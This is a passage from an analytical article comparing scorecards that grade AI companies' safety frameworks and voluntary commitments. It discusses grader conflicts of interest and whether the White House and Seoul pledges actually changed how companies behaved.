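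The choice of criteria can change the rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how the company will monitor models after release. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it also counted work outside the frameworks.

Graders can have interests of their own. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked it third of the 12 companies. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so anyone can check whether they were too generous. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call it organised to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Credit for the survey rewards openness, but credit for the endorsement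 has little to do with whether a company kept its earlier promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three scorecards, so that result doesn't depend on any one grader's criteria. It may still depend on disclosure, because all three graders rely heavily on what companies publish, and both companies publish a lot.

### Whether the promises changed anything

The scorecards are weakest at showing whether companies would have done the same things anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Four of the six founded the forum in the same month they made the commitments, so they were evidently interested in safety work, or in being seen to do it, regardless of what they signed. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the early signatories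 scored well because the commitments already suited how they worked.

The frameworks offer slightly better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before the promise, so those don't count on this test. The promise is more likely to have influenced the six frameworks published in the days before the Paris summit. Those companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, but that doesn't explain why they published in February.

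Later changes are harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's code also requires a framework. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as these legal deadlines approached. If Mistral or Z.ai published a framework now, it would be hard to know whether a promise from 2024 had anything to do with it.
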